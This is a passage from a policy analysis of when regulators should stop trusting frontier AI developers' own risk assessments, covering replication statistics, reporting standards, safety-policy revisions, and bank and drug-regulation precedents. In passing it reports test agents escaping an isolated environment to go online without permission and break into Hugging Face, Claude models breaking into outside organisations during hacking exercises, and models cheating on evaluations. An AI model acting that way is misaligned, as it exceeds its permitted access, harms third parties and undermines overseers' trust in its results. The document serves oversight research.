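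*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes that researchers publish the records of a model's runs together with the rule used to score them, so that others can apply a different rule to the same runs. SecureBio, which writes biology tests for AI models, reports that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests, so how they compare with other models depends on how the scoring rule counts refusals.

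Small samples can also make results seem inconsistent. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that one checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later checkpoint in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the later checkpoint was better.

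Fisher's exact test shows why. It gives the probability that, if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 attempts succeed. In 62,120 of them, one checkpoint gets at most three successes and the other gets at least six. The probability is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes in its ten attempts to meet that threshold. With 30 attempts each, the same success rates, 9 and 18 successes, would have been enough (*p* ≈ 0.04).

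Failing to establish a difference between the checkpoints doesn't show that they were equally capable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the later checkpoint's results as stronger, partly because in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", that no model had completed before. Even a proven difference would not have been an inconsistency, because AISI had tested two versions of the model. A regulator needs reports that identify the exact checkpoint so that it doesn't mistake a model update for an unreliable test.

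### Repeating a developer's test

If a regulator has the same version of the model and the same harness, she can repeat the developer's test. Suppose the developer reports 12 successes in 100 attempts at a dangerous task and the regulator finds 24 in 100. Together they have 36 successes in 200 attempts, or 18%. If the true rate were 18% for both, the standard error of the difference between their results would be

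*√(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.054*.

The difference of 0.12 is about 2.2 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.2). A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.03). This is fair evidence that the two tests differed in some way, but the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 22.5 percentage points. The calculation can't identify the cause, so the regulator should first check whether her harness or settings differed from the developer's, since either could explain the gap.

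How much the gap matters depends on the danger threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the developer's result is below it and the regulator's is above it, so the developer's conclusion is in doubt. If the threshold is 50%, both results support the same conclusion. A trigger should therefore require a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance and would change what the developer had to do.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of results the regulator checks. If the regulator repeats 20 results and treats any *p* below 0.05 as a failure, a developer whose figures are all accurate still has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of failing at least once.

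A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so a result counts as different only if *p* < 0.0025. The developer in the example would pass under this rule, because the regulator would have needed at least 30 successes to fail it. But the rule misses too many real differences. With 100 attempts on each side, it would detect a difference between true success rates of 12% and 24% only about one time in five.

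The regulator would do better to test in two stages. She could screen each result at the 0.05 significance level, then have both sides make 400 fresh attempts at any task where their results differed significantly. Only a second significant difference in the same direction would count. An accurate result would then have about a one in 800 chance (0.05 × 0.025) of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 results would be about 2.5%. She would still detect a true difference between 12% and 24% about 60% of the time, and she would need the larger test only when a result looked wrong.

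An evaluator who reruns a developer's tests should also look for a pattern across results that pass individually. If the developer's errors were random, the evaluator's success rates would be higher than the developer's about half the time. The chance of their being higher in at least 15 of 20 unrelated tests would be only about 2%, so that result would give her reason to look for a shared cause, such as a weak harness or selective reporting.

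A fixed margin would be simpler, but results would exceed it very often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published AI test results. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, the results diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of these gaps may reflect different settings rather than mistakes, and a regulator that treated each one as a failed replication would spend most of its time on them.

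### What outsiders can reproduce

To repeat a test, outsiders need to know the settings the developer used, such as the prompt, the limit on the length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure in their collection. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had no other party's score for comparison.

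The collection covers 5,816 models and tests of all kinds, so these figures don't measure how well frontier developers report tests for dangerous capabilities. It also draws on a community database, which may lack details that a developer gave in the text of a long report.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under these criteria, developers should state exactly which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is. They should also state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they committed to this in advance. The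 criteria assess only the quality of the report, so a developer could score well by fully describing a useless test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. None met the other seven. The reports did not give example questions, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have proved their conclusions wrong. Even the best-reported tests at each company left out about half of what STREAM asks for or more:

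| Report | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The scores depend on the judgement of three people who had all helped to write STREAM, although they invited the companies to challenge their assessments. The reports also came out before STREAM existed. The scorers thought that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the results may be too harsh on later reports.

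A report can describe its method accurately and still mislead. OpenAI tested o3 and its older model o1 on practical virology knowledge, using questions with one correct answer each. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. This wasn't misreporting, because OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI hadn't warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

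The public will still be unable to reproduce some results. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may depend on private models, software or questions. They suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, which can vouch for them in the report. A regulator should not stop relying on a developer's assessments just because the public can't repeat a biological weapons test. The regulator has a much better reason to do so if it receives the questions, test harness, settings and model version in confidence and still can't get the developer's result.

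Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sort the evidence for such claims into three tiers. Authors would publish the evidence when that is safe and otherwise show it to confidential reviewers. If confidential review is also impossible, they could still mention the claim, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

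A regulator could adopt the same rule for self-assessments. The developer could keep its secrets, but would have to treat the model as dangerous in any respect that nobody else could check. The paper's example is Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model, and AISI published its own evaluation, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the central safety claims because key sections were redacted and many tests relied on Anthropic's internal methods.

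Developers could also check one another. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025), and they published the results on 27 August. Such tests can expose behaviour that a developer's own tests miss, but they don't show whether the developer's published scores can be reproduced. To check that, Anthropic would have needed OpenAI's prompts, harness and scoring rules so that it could repeat a test OpenAI had already reported. The outside tests of Sol and Mythos Preview in 2026 weren't replications either, since METR and AISI used their own tasks.

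### Changing the standard between models

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made its largest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions set capability thresholds in advance and required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed one. They also implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this implied promise and turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

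Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: it had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example of ambiguity was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

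Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change how a developer measures risk. Anthropic promised less because governments were slow and safeguards were expensive, but neither affects whether a model has a particular capability. A regulator should accept these two reasons, if at all, only for changing what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the previous policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the promise. The remaining threshold for automated research is much higher and applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

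A regulator should examine the timing of the policy change. Anthropic's announcement acknowledged that some models had clearly approached its thresholds. In the staff survey for its February risk report, which METR criticised, some employees had at first declined to call it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The policy that took effect the same month no longer included that test. This doesn't show that the survey caused the change, and Anthropic publicly explained its reasons for the new policy. But to rule out that Anthropic changed the threshold because a model was about to cross it, the regulator would need dated drafts from before the survey.

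Williams and Freund report another justification for the revision. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They first reacted negatively to the revision, but came to think that admitting constraints was better than retaining promises the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

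Williams and Freund found no explanation for one change to Anthropic's policy, the removal of references to cyber operations. The policy had never listed cyber operations as a formal risk category, only as a capability under "active assessment". Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A regulator should ask Anthropic for its reason before drawing any conclusion from the missing explanation.

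Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more revisions by 8 July. Anthropic's version list includes marked-up copies showing every change in versions 3.1 to 3.3, but no such copy for the much larger change to version 3.0. A full record makes it harder to move a threshold unnoticed, though it doesn't make assessments under different versions comparable.

A regulator could deal with this by requiring developers to assess the next model under both the old and new standards. If a developer loosened a standard after it had begun testing a model, the old standard would still determine what safeguards that model needed, but a stricter standard could apply at once. When only the scoring rule changes, reporting both results takes little extra work, as METR showed with Sol.

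Changing the harness takes more work because the developer has to run the tests twice, but AISI already does something similar. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tests so that it can compare them over time, even though this understates what they can do. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens. A developer could likewise use an old set-up to track the trend and its best one to judge the danger.

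### Refusing a company's own data

American drug regulation has separate rules for poor laboratory work and for false statements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on safety studies that companies and their laboratories carry out. Under section 58.202 of its regulations, the FDA may disqualify a laboratory only if it finds all of the following:

- the laboratory failed to comply with the rules for such studies;
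- this harmed the validity of the studies;
- lesser measures, such as warnings or rejecting individual studies, have not secured compliance or probably won't.

The laboratory also has an opportunity for a hearing.

The same conditions would suit an AI developer with poor methods. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would not meet them. Even if a permission had required accurate survey records, a correction would probably have been enough. A developer would meet them if it kept testing its models with refusals switched on, in breach of its permission and after two warnings that this hid dangerous abilities. It would have broken a rule, its results would be invalid, and lesser measures would have failed.

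When the FDA refuses to consider a study in support of an application, the applicant must still submit the results if another rule requires it. An AI regulator should likewise require a developer to report any test in which a model looked dangerous, even if it no longer accepts the developer's word that the model is safe.

The FDA adopted its policy on false statements, which became known as the Application Integrity Policy, in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The policy followed investigations into generic drug makers that began in 1988. According to the FDA, eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, and four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities. Under the policy, the FDA can postpone its scientific review of a company's applications while it checks whether the data are valid. The company can take corrective steps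 to restore the agency's confidence, and the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* includes a procedure for lifting the measure. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* names the companies affected.

A company caught falsifying one application may have falsified others, so the FDA's policy is to check the others before relying on them. California's SB 53 also penalises material false statements, but a violation doesn't affect the status of the developer's other assessments.

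An AI regulator could excuse honest and reasonable mistakes, as SB 53 does, provided the developer corrected them. If a developer knowingly misreported a material result, the regulator could suspend its reliance on all the developer's current assessments until someone independent had checked them against the original records. The FDA can keep a new drug off the market by halting its review of the application, because the company needs FDA approval to sell the drug. Halting review of a frontier developer's reports would not have the same effect in California, where the developer needs no such approval and could keep selling its model.

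The FDA's policy also allowed exceptions. According to a letter quoted by the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the agency generally wouldn't suspend its review of an innovative drug that might offer a medically important advantage. AI companies could ask for similar treatment for their most capable models. But under the FDA's exception, the agency's own scientists could keep examining the drug while it checked the company's data. An AI regulator that did no assessment of its own would have to keep trusting the developer that had misled it about the models whose risks were hardest to judge.

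## How objective the triggers can be

The triggers proposed so far contain phrases that lawyers could dispute at length, such as "comparable effort", "reasonable belief" and "knowingly withholds". A developer that might lose its permission would want more precise wording, as would a regulator who had to defend a decision in court. Both might ask for objective triggers, but a trigger can be objective in one sense and not in another.

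### Three meanings of "objective"

A trigger can be objective because it is measurable, because independent judges who saw the same evidence would agree on whether it had occurred, or because the regulator set it before the case arose.

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is a measurement, but judges could put it anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how they treated cheating. Nobody can measure whether an executive knew a statement was false, but people who read his email admitting it would agree that he did. California's SB 813 stated in advance that an auditor can lose its status for conduct that reasonably calls its competence into question, but nobody can measure such conduct, and judges could easily disagree about it.

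Fixing a condition in advance is also useful because a regulator who chooses a threshold after a scandal already knows which company it will catch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level chosen "when everyone was calm".

A formula can look more objective than it is. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes scoring how thoroughly experts have attacked a model by multiplying each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the ordinary interface, so 500 hours through the interface count as much as 100 hours with full access if the testers are equally independent. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders,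 and competent testers could disagree about whether those two efforts are equal.

The four grounds for withdrawing reliance are each objective in some respects and not in others:

| Ground | What someone can measure | Where judges would agree or disagree | What the regulator can fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed capability | The score, the threshold and the number of attempts | They would usually agree that a second party reproduced the result, but might dispute whether its effort was comparable | The threshold, test conditions and time limit |
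| Serious incident | Deaths, systems entered, days until the report | They would usually agree on what happened, but might dispute whether the developer should have foreseen it | Deadlines and known kinds of incident |
| Audit finding | Documents withheld, repair dates missed | They would agree about a refusal of access more often than about the overall risk | Access duties and repair deadlines |
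| Inconsistent or unreproducible methods | The gap between two results, missing settings | They would agree about a failed replication more often than about why a developer changed its standard | The statistical test and the required records |

For each trigger, it is easier to establish what happened than what it reveals about the developer's judgement. A late report is objective in all three senses, but a company may report late because its lawyers are slow and still assess risk very well. Whether a developer should have foreseen an accident is much more relevant to its reliability, but much harder to settle. A regulator who used only the most objective triggers would enforce deadlines strictly and rarely examine developers' judgement.

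### A trading desk that loses its model

Bank regulators have a trigger that is objective in all three senses and also tests what they care about. It applies to a single trading desk, a group of traders who manage a defined set of investments. Each day, the desk's risk model forecasts two losses, one that the desk should exceed on only 1% of days and one that it should exceed on only 2.5%. A day when the loss is larger than forecast is called an exception.

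Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a trading desk must switch from its own model to the standard formula for calculating its capital requirement if it has more than 12 exceptions to the 1% forecast, or more than 30 to the 2.5% forecast, in the most recent 12 months. National authorities have to put this rule into effect.

The Committee has also addressed several ways a bank could dispute the count. The bank compares each forecast with the desk's actual result and with a hypothetical result that assumes the desk kept the previous evening's positions all day. It counts the exceptions for each comparison separately and uses the larger number. If a result or forecast is missing, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. An AI regulator could similarly treat any required test as failed if the developer can't produce the logs.

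The desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether its risk model values positions much as the bank's main pricing systems do. The test compares the daily profits and losses from the two over 250 trading days. The desk falls into the red zone, and loses permission to use its model, if the correlation between the two rankings of the days by profit or loss is below 0.70, or if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is above 0.12.

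To get the model back, the desk needs a correlation above 0.80, a gap below 0.09 and an acceptable number of exceptions over the past 12 months. At a correlation of 0.75, a desk that had lost its model at 0.69 would stay on the standard formula, while a desk that had slipped from 0.85 would keep its model. Under a related standard on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website, banks repeat both tests every quarter. With a single cut-off, a desk near the line might lose and regain its model several times in two years.

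This works because a year has about 250 trading days, and on each of them the market shows whether the forecast was good enough. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions a year to its 1% forecast. If the days are independent, the chance of 13 or more is about two in a million, so the trigger almost never fires by mistake. But it tolerates some poor models. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for different cut-offs with 250 independent forecasts:

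| Exceptions needed to reject a model | Accurate models wrongly rejected | Models with three times too many exceptions wrongly accepted | Models with five times too many wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 77.9% | 19.5% |
| 13 | Under 0.1% | 96.0% | 51.8% |

No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. The Basel Committee therefore divided the results for a bank-wide model into three zones instead of setting a single threshold. Up to four exceptions are no cause for concern, and ten or more almost certainly indicate a faulty model. If there are five to nine, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information before she acts. Even at ten or more, she can choose whether to withdraw the model. Bank supervisors want this room for judgement even with 250 forecasts a year, and an AI regulator will need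 more of it because it will have far fewer forecasts.

### When there are only a few assessments

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put frontier training runs at only one or two a year among the few companies capable of them. Developers now release models more often, but we can learn almost nothing about a developer's judgement from correct reports about harmless models, because that judgement is tested only when the developer assesses a model that has the dangerous capability.

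Suppose that 10% of developers are unreliable, and that they miss 40% of the capabilities present (earlier examples used 50%), while reliable developers miss 5%. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. An unreliable developer is eight times as likely to miss a capability, so one miss raises the probability that a developer is unreliable from 10% to about 47%, and a second raises it to about 88%.

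These probabilities apply to a developer that had one or two opportunities to find a capability and missed every one. Each capability a developer finds is evidence that it is reliable, because a reliable developer would find it 95% of the time and an unreliable one only 60%. If a developer had eight opportunities and missed two, the probability that it is unreliable is only about 31%. A regulator who counts misses without counting opportunities would treat that developer the same as one that missed two out of two.

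If the regulator has to choose a rule before she knows the results, she also needs to know how often it would fire in a year:

| Opportunities in a year | Misses needed | Fires on a reliable developer | Fires on an unreliable developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 34% | 98% |
| 8 | 2 | 6% | 89% |
| 3 | 1 | 14% | 78% |
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 35% |

With eight opportunities, a two-miss rule works quite well. But reliable developers are nine times as common as unreliable ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces several false alarms. Among 100 developers, the two-miss rule would fire on about five reliable ones and nine unreliable ones, compared with about 30 reliable ones and ten unreliable ones under a one-miss rule.

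With three opportunities, the two-miss rule lets almost two-thirds of unreliable developers through. The regulator could collect about nine opportunities by counting over three years instead of one. But by then the developer might have replaced its testing team and methods, and its models would be far more capable than those it had misjudged at the start.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent and that someone discovers every miss. If a developer uses the same weak harness for every model, one flaw could cause several misses. A second miss with the same cause as the first adds little evidence, so the probability stays close to 47%. A regulator should therefore count separate causes, which means investigating each miss before counting it.

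If people discover only half of all misses, the two-miss rule with eight opportunities catches about 50% of unreliable developers instead of 89%. Uneven discovery is worse. It can arise because outsiders can more easily test a model that anyone can use than one restricted to a few customers. If outsiders found every miss by a reliable developer with public models, but only one in eight by an unreliable developer with restricted models, both would have a visible miss rate of 5%, and a discovered miss would not help distinguish them.

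The result also depends on the starting figure of 10%. If only 5% of developers were unreliable, one miss would raise the probability to about 30%, while if 20% were, it would raise it to about 67%. Anyone can count the misses, but until the regulator has years of records, she has to guess the rates needed to interpret the count.

### How sure the regulator must be

Even if the regulator knew exactly how likely a developer was to be unreliable, she would still have to decide how likely is too likely. Let *p* be that probability, *C* the cost of wrongly revoking a reliable developer's permission, and *L* the cost of wrongly continuing to rely on an unreliable one. On average, revoking costs *(1 − p) × C* and relying costs *p × L*. Revoking is the cheaper choice when

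*p × L > (1 − p) × C*,

which rearranges to

*p > C / (C + L)*.

If wrongly revoking the permission and wrongly relying on the developer are equally bad, the regulator should revoke when the probability that the developer is unreliable exceeds 50%. A single miss raises it only to 47%. If wrongly relying is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33% and one miss is enough. If it is more than nine times as bad, the threshold falls below 10%. The regulator then shouldn't have granted the permission to a developer she knew nothing about, because the chance that it was unreliable was already above the threshold.

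Whoever writes a trigger chooses a ratio of *L* to *C*, perhaps without realising it. With the error rates above, if a developer's only opportunity ended in a miss, waiting for a second miss makes sense only if *L* is less than about 1.1 times *C*. Many people would set *L* much higher than that for wrongly trusting a company about a biological weapons capability. They could still oppose revocation after one miss if a review would settle the question before the developer released another model.

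*L* is the extra harm from relying on the developer instead of whoever would replace it as assessor. If government testers would miss as many capabilities as the developer, *L* is zero, and revoking the permission would prevent no harm. A milder measure has a smaller *C*, so the regulator needs less evidence to justify it. If an unnecessary review does one-twentieth as much harm as a necessary one would prevent, the threshold is about 5%. That is below the starting probability of 10%, so regular reviews would be worthwhile even if no trigger had fired.

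Economists can estimate parts of *C*, such as the revenue lost to a delayed release or the salaries of outside assessors. They can also estimate how likely a missed capability is to lead to deaths. But data can't determine how many months without a useful medical model are worth a one-in-10,000 reduction in the chance of a thousand deaths. The two errors also hurt different people. A wrongful revocation mostly hurts the company and its customers, while the victims of a missed capability may never have used the model. A legislature should therefore set the ratio and publish it, since voters can remove legislators who choose badly. The regulator's statisticians could then use the ratio to calculate how many misses should trigger revocation.

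### Precise rules and broad standards

A trigger can be a precise rule, such as "two reproduced misses within 12 months", or a broad standard, such as the regulator "no longer has reasonable confidence in the developer's assessments". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare this to the choice between a speed limit of 70 miles an hour and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and think different requirements can belong at different points on it.

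Precise rules let developers know in advance what would make them lose their permission. They formally treat every company the same, and a regulator can usually enforce them more cheaply because she doesn't have to argue each case from the beginning. Precise rules also help her resist pressure. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, governments depend on the AI companies they regulate for some of their operations, and in some cases for investments and taxes. If a minister asks the regulator to go easy on one of these companies, she can point to a published threshold.

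Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 support the case for rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. The government had not published the criteria for its reviews. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. Her precedent is export control rules, where the government published limits such as the length of encryption keys but kept its methods of assessment secret. She is writing about permission to release a model, but a developer that might lose permission to assess its own risks has the same interest in knowing the conditions.

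Precise rules work badly when something new happens. A list of incidents drafted before May 2026 would probably not have included test agents using an improvised message board to move through a company's network. A broad standard would cover that incident without an amendment.

Companies can also game precise rules. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emission limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to operate on the sick. Under a two-miss rule, an AI developer could combine eight absence claims into one broad claim about "dangerous capabilities", so that it could never have more than one miss per model. It could also delay a risky release until an earlier miss was more than 12 months old. The regulator could prevent the first trick by writing the list of claims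 herself, and the second by counting assessments instead of months, but developers would look for other ways around the rule.

Metrics also go out of date. Early frontier AI rules applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is easy to measure and known before training begins. But Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. De Mooy adds that developers can stay under the limit by training just below it, getting more from the same computing power, or improving a model after its main training run. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a stronger model could not score higher.

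A metric can also depend on the judgement it is supposed to check. Mehta proposes estimating how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach. A very capable model in a perfect sandbox would score almost zero. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an environment that OpenAI described as highly isolated, so a score based on that description would have been low until they got out. Mehta partly guards against this by setting a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models.

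Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as regulators gain expertise. They base this on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators know less than the companies. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but think it is unclear whether this favours principles or rules, because a company may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule. Regulation does not always become more precise with experience. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island.

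The argument for using principles instead of specific rules is weaker for revocation triggers than for safety practices. A rule that prescribes how to test a model could lock in a bad method, but a rule about what happens when someone reproduces a capability that a developer's tests missed leaves developers free to improve those tests. The argument also depends on large developers being able to cope with uncertainty about their duties, and uncertainty about losing a permission is harder to plan around. However, regulators' lack of knowledge is as much of a problem for triggers as for safety practices, because a regulator who doesn't know how often good developers miss capabilities can't choose a sensible number of misses to trigger revocation.

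A regulator could use precise rules for refusals of access, missing logs and late reports, where the facts are clear, and a broad standard for poor judgement. To limit discretion under that standard, the regulator could borrow what Mehta calls "guided discretion" from bank regulation, in which officials publish a standard indicator and must respond to it in public, but still make the final decision. For AI developers, the indicator could be the number of misses with separate causes out of all known opportunities. A regulator who took no action after two misses in three opportunities would have to explain why.

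### Indicators tied to a developer's own assumptions

Safety engineers can combine a precise trigger with a flexible assessment by starting with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Developers choose their own argument but must state the assumptions behind it.

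One assumption in the example is that a model will not improve beyond a set margin after the assessment. The margin covers a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and some additional training, measured against 10% of the computing power used in the main training run. If the model exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Anyone with the training records can measure the extra computing power, but a year of expected progress is a forecast. The developer would have to state it as a score before anyone could tell when the model had exceeded it.

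A safety performance indicator checks whether such an assumption still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires these indicators so that information from real use can expose weaknesses in the original design. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines each indicator as a metric and a threshold that support a particular claim in the safety case. To turn a camera's 1% rate of missed pedestrians into an indicator, someone has to work out how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair its argument.

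Indicators of this kind could have exposed several of the failures of 2026. The assumptions and thresholds below are hypothetical:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents use the network only to install software through an internal service | Connections to anything else | 0 | Staff saw agents online without permission in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face |
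| Every machine that Claude can reach in a hacking exercise belongs to the exercise | Outside machines within reach | 0 | Claude models broke into three organisations, starting in April |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters cover every user | Share of conversations without filters | 0% | The filters were off for contractors for eleven months |

Such indicators partly make up for the shortage of data. A developer may have only three opportunities a year to miss a dangerous capability, but Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for unauthorised access. With that many observations, the regulator can allow for occasional failures, as Koopman and Kane recommend. They point out that if a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for.

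Suppose Anthropic's safety case had allowed one break-in per 100,000 runs. Anthropic would have expected about 1.4 break-ins in the runs it searched. The chance of at least one would have been about 76%, but the chance of the six it found would have been only about 0.3%. The 0.3% figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the six runs shared a badly isolated test network and so weren't independent. The regulator would still have good reason to ask about the network.

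Most indicators of this kind test safeguards and working practices. They show much less about whether a developer can recognise a dangerous biological capability, because that work doesn't produce daily results. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's set of four prediction tasks for Astra, each with a warning line that supports the company's conclusion about biological risk. But these tasks give only a few scores for each model, so the regulator would again have to decide from very little data.

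Irrelevant indicators divert attention from real hazards and leave managers driven by numbers, according to *Safety Performance Indicators*, guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. A developer could also leave the assumption most likely to fail off its list, so the regulator would need to approve the list and auditors would need to look for missing assumptions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics' concern that safety cases can give false assurance, and say there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

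If every crossed threshold counted towards revocation, developers would choose thresholds they could never cross. A better rule would require a developer to report the failure and correct its safety case within, say, 30 days. The developer would also have to stop the affected activity in the meantime if the safety of people outside the company depended on the failed assumption. The regulator would suspend the permission if the developer neither reported the failure nor corrected the safety case. This trigger is objective in all three senses, and it is also good evidence about the developer's judgement, because the developer would have kept relying on an argument it knew had failed.

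## How automatic revocation should be

A trigger can have an objective condition and still leave the regulator free to do nothing when a developer meets it. Legislators could define a missed capability precisely enough that judges would agree on whether one had occurred, then write that the regulator "may" suspend the developer's permission. Bank regulation uses both automatic and discretionary revocation. A trading desk with too many exceptions automatically loses permission to use its own risk model, while a supervisor can choose whether to withdraw permission for a bank-wide model.

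### Four degrees of automatic effect

| Effect | What happens once the condition is met | Who has to act to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | Nothing, unless the regulator decides otherwise | The regulator |
| Mandatory review | The regulator must re-examine her reliance by a deadline, and the developer keeps its permission in the meantime | The regulator |
| Suspension unless the developer rebuts | Reliance stops at once and resumes if the developer wins a hearing | The developer |
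| Revocation without a decision | The permission ends until the regulator grants it again | The developer |

The most important difference between the options is whether the developer keeps its permission while a decision is delayed. Under discretion or mandatory review, it keeps its permission until the dispute is resolved, so its lawyers have reason to prolong the dispute. Under automatic suspension, the developer wants a quick hearing and will readily provide its test logs.

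Even when revocation is automatic, someone has to decide whether the developer has met the condition for it. A regulator who doesn't want to revoke a permission could avoid it by finding that a second party's effort wasn't quite comparable with the developer's. Automatic revocation therefore works best with conditions that leave little room for judgment, such as a refusal of access.

### The argument from delay

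The argument for automatic revocation is that regulators tend to delay when they must decide case by case, that delay is harmful, and that rules fixed in advance prevent it. The United States Congress acted on the same reasoning in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, when it required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" (PCA) against weak banks.

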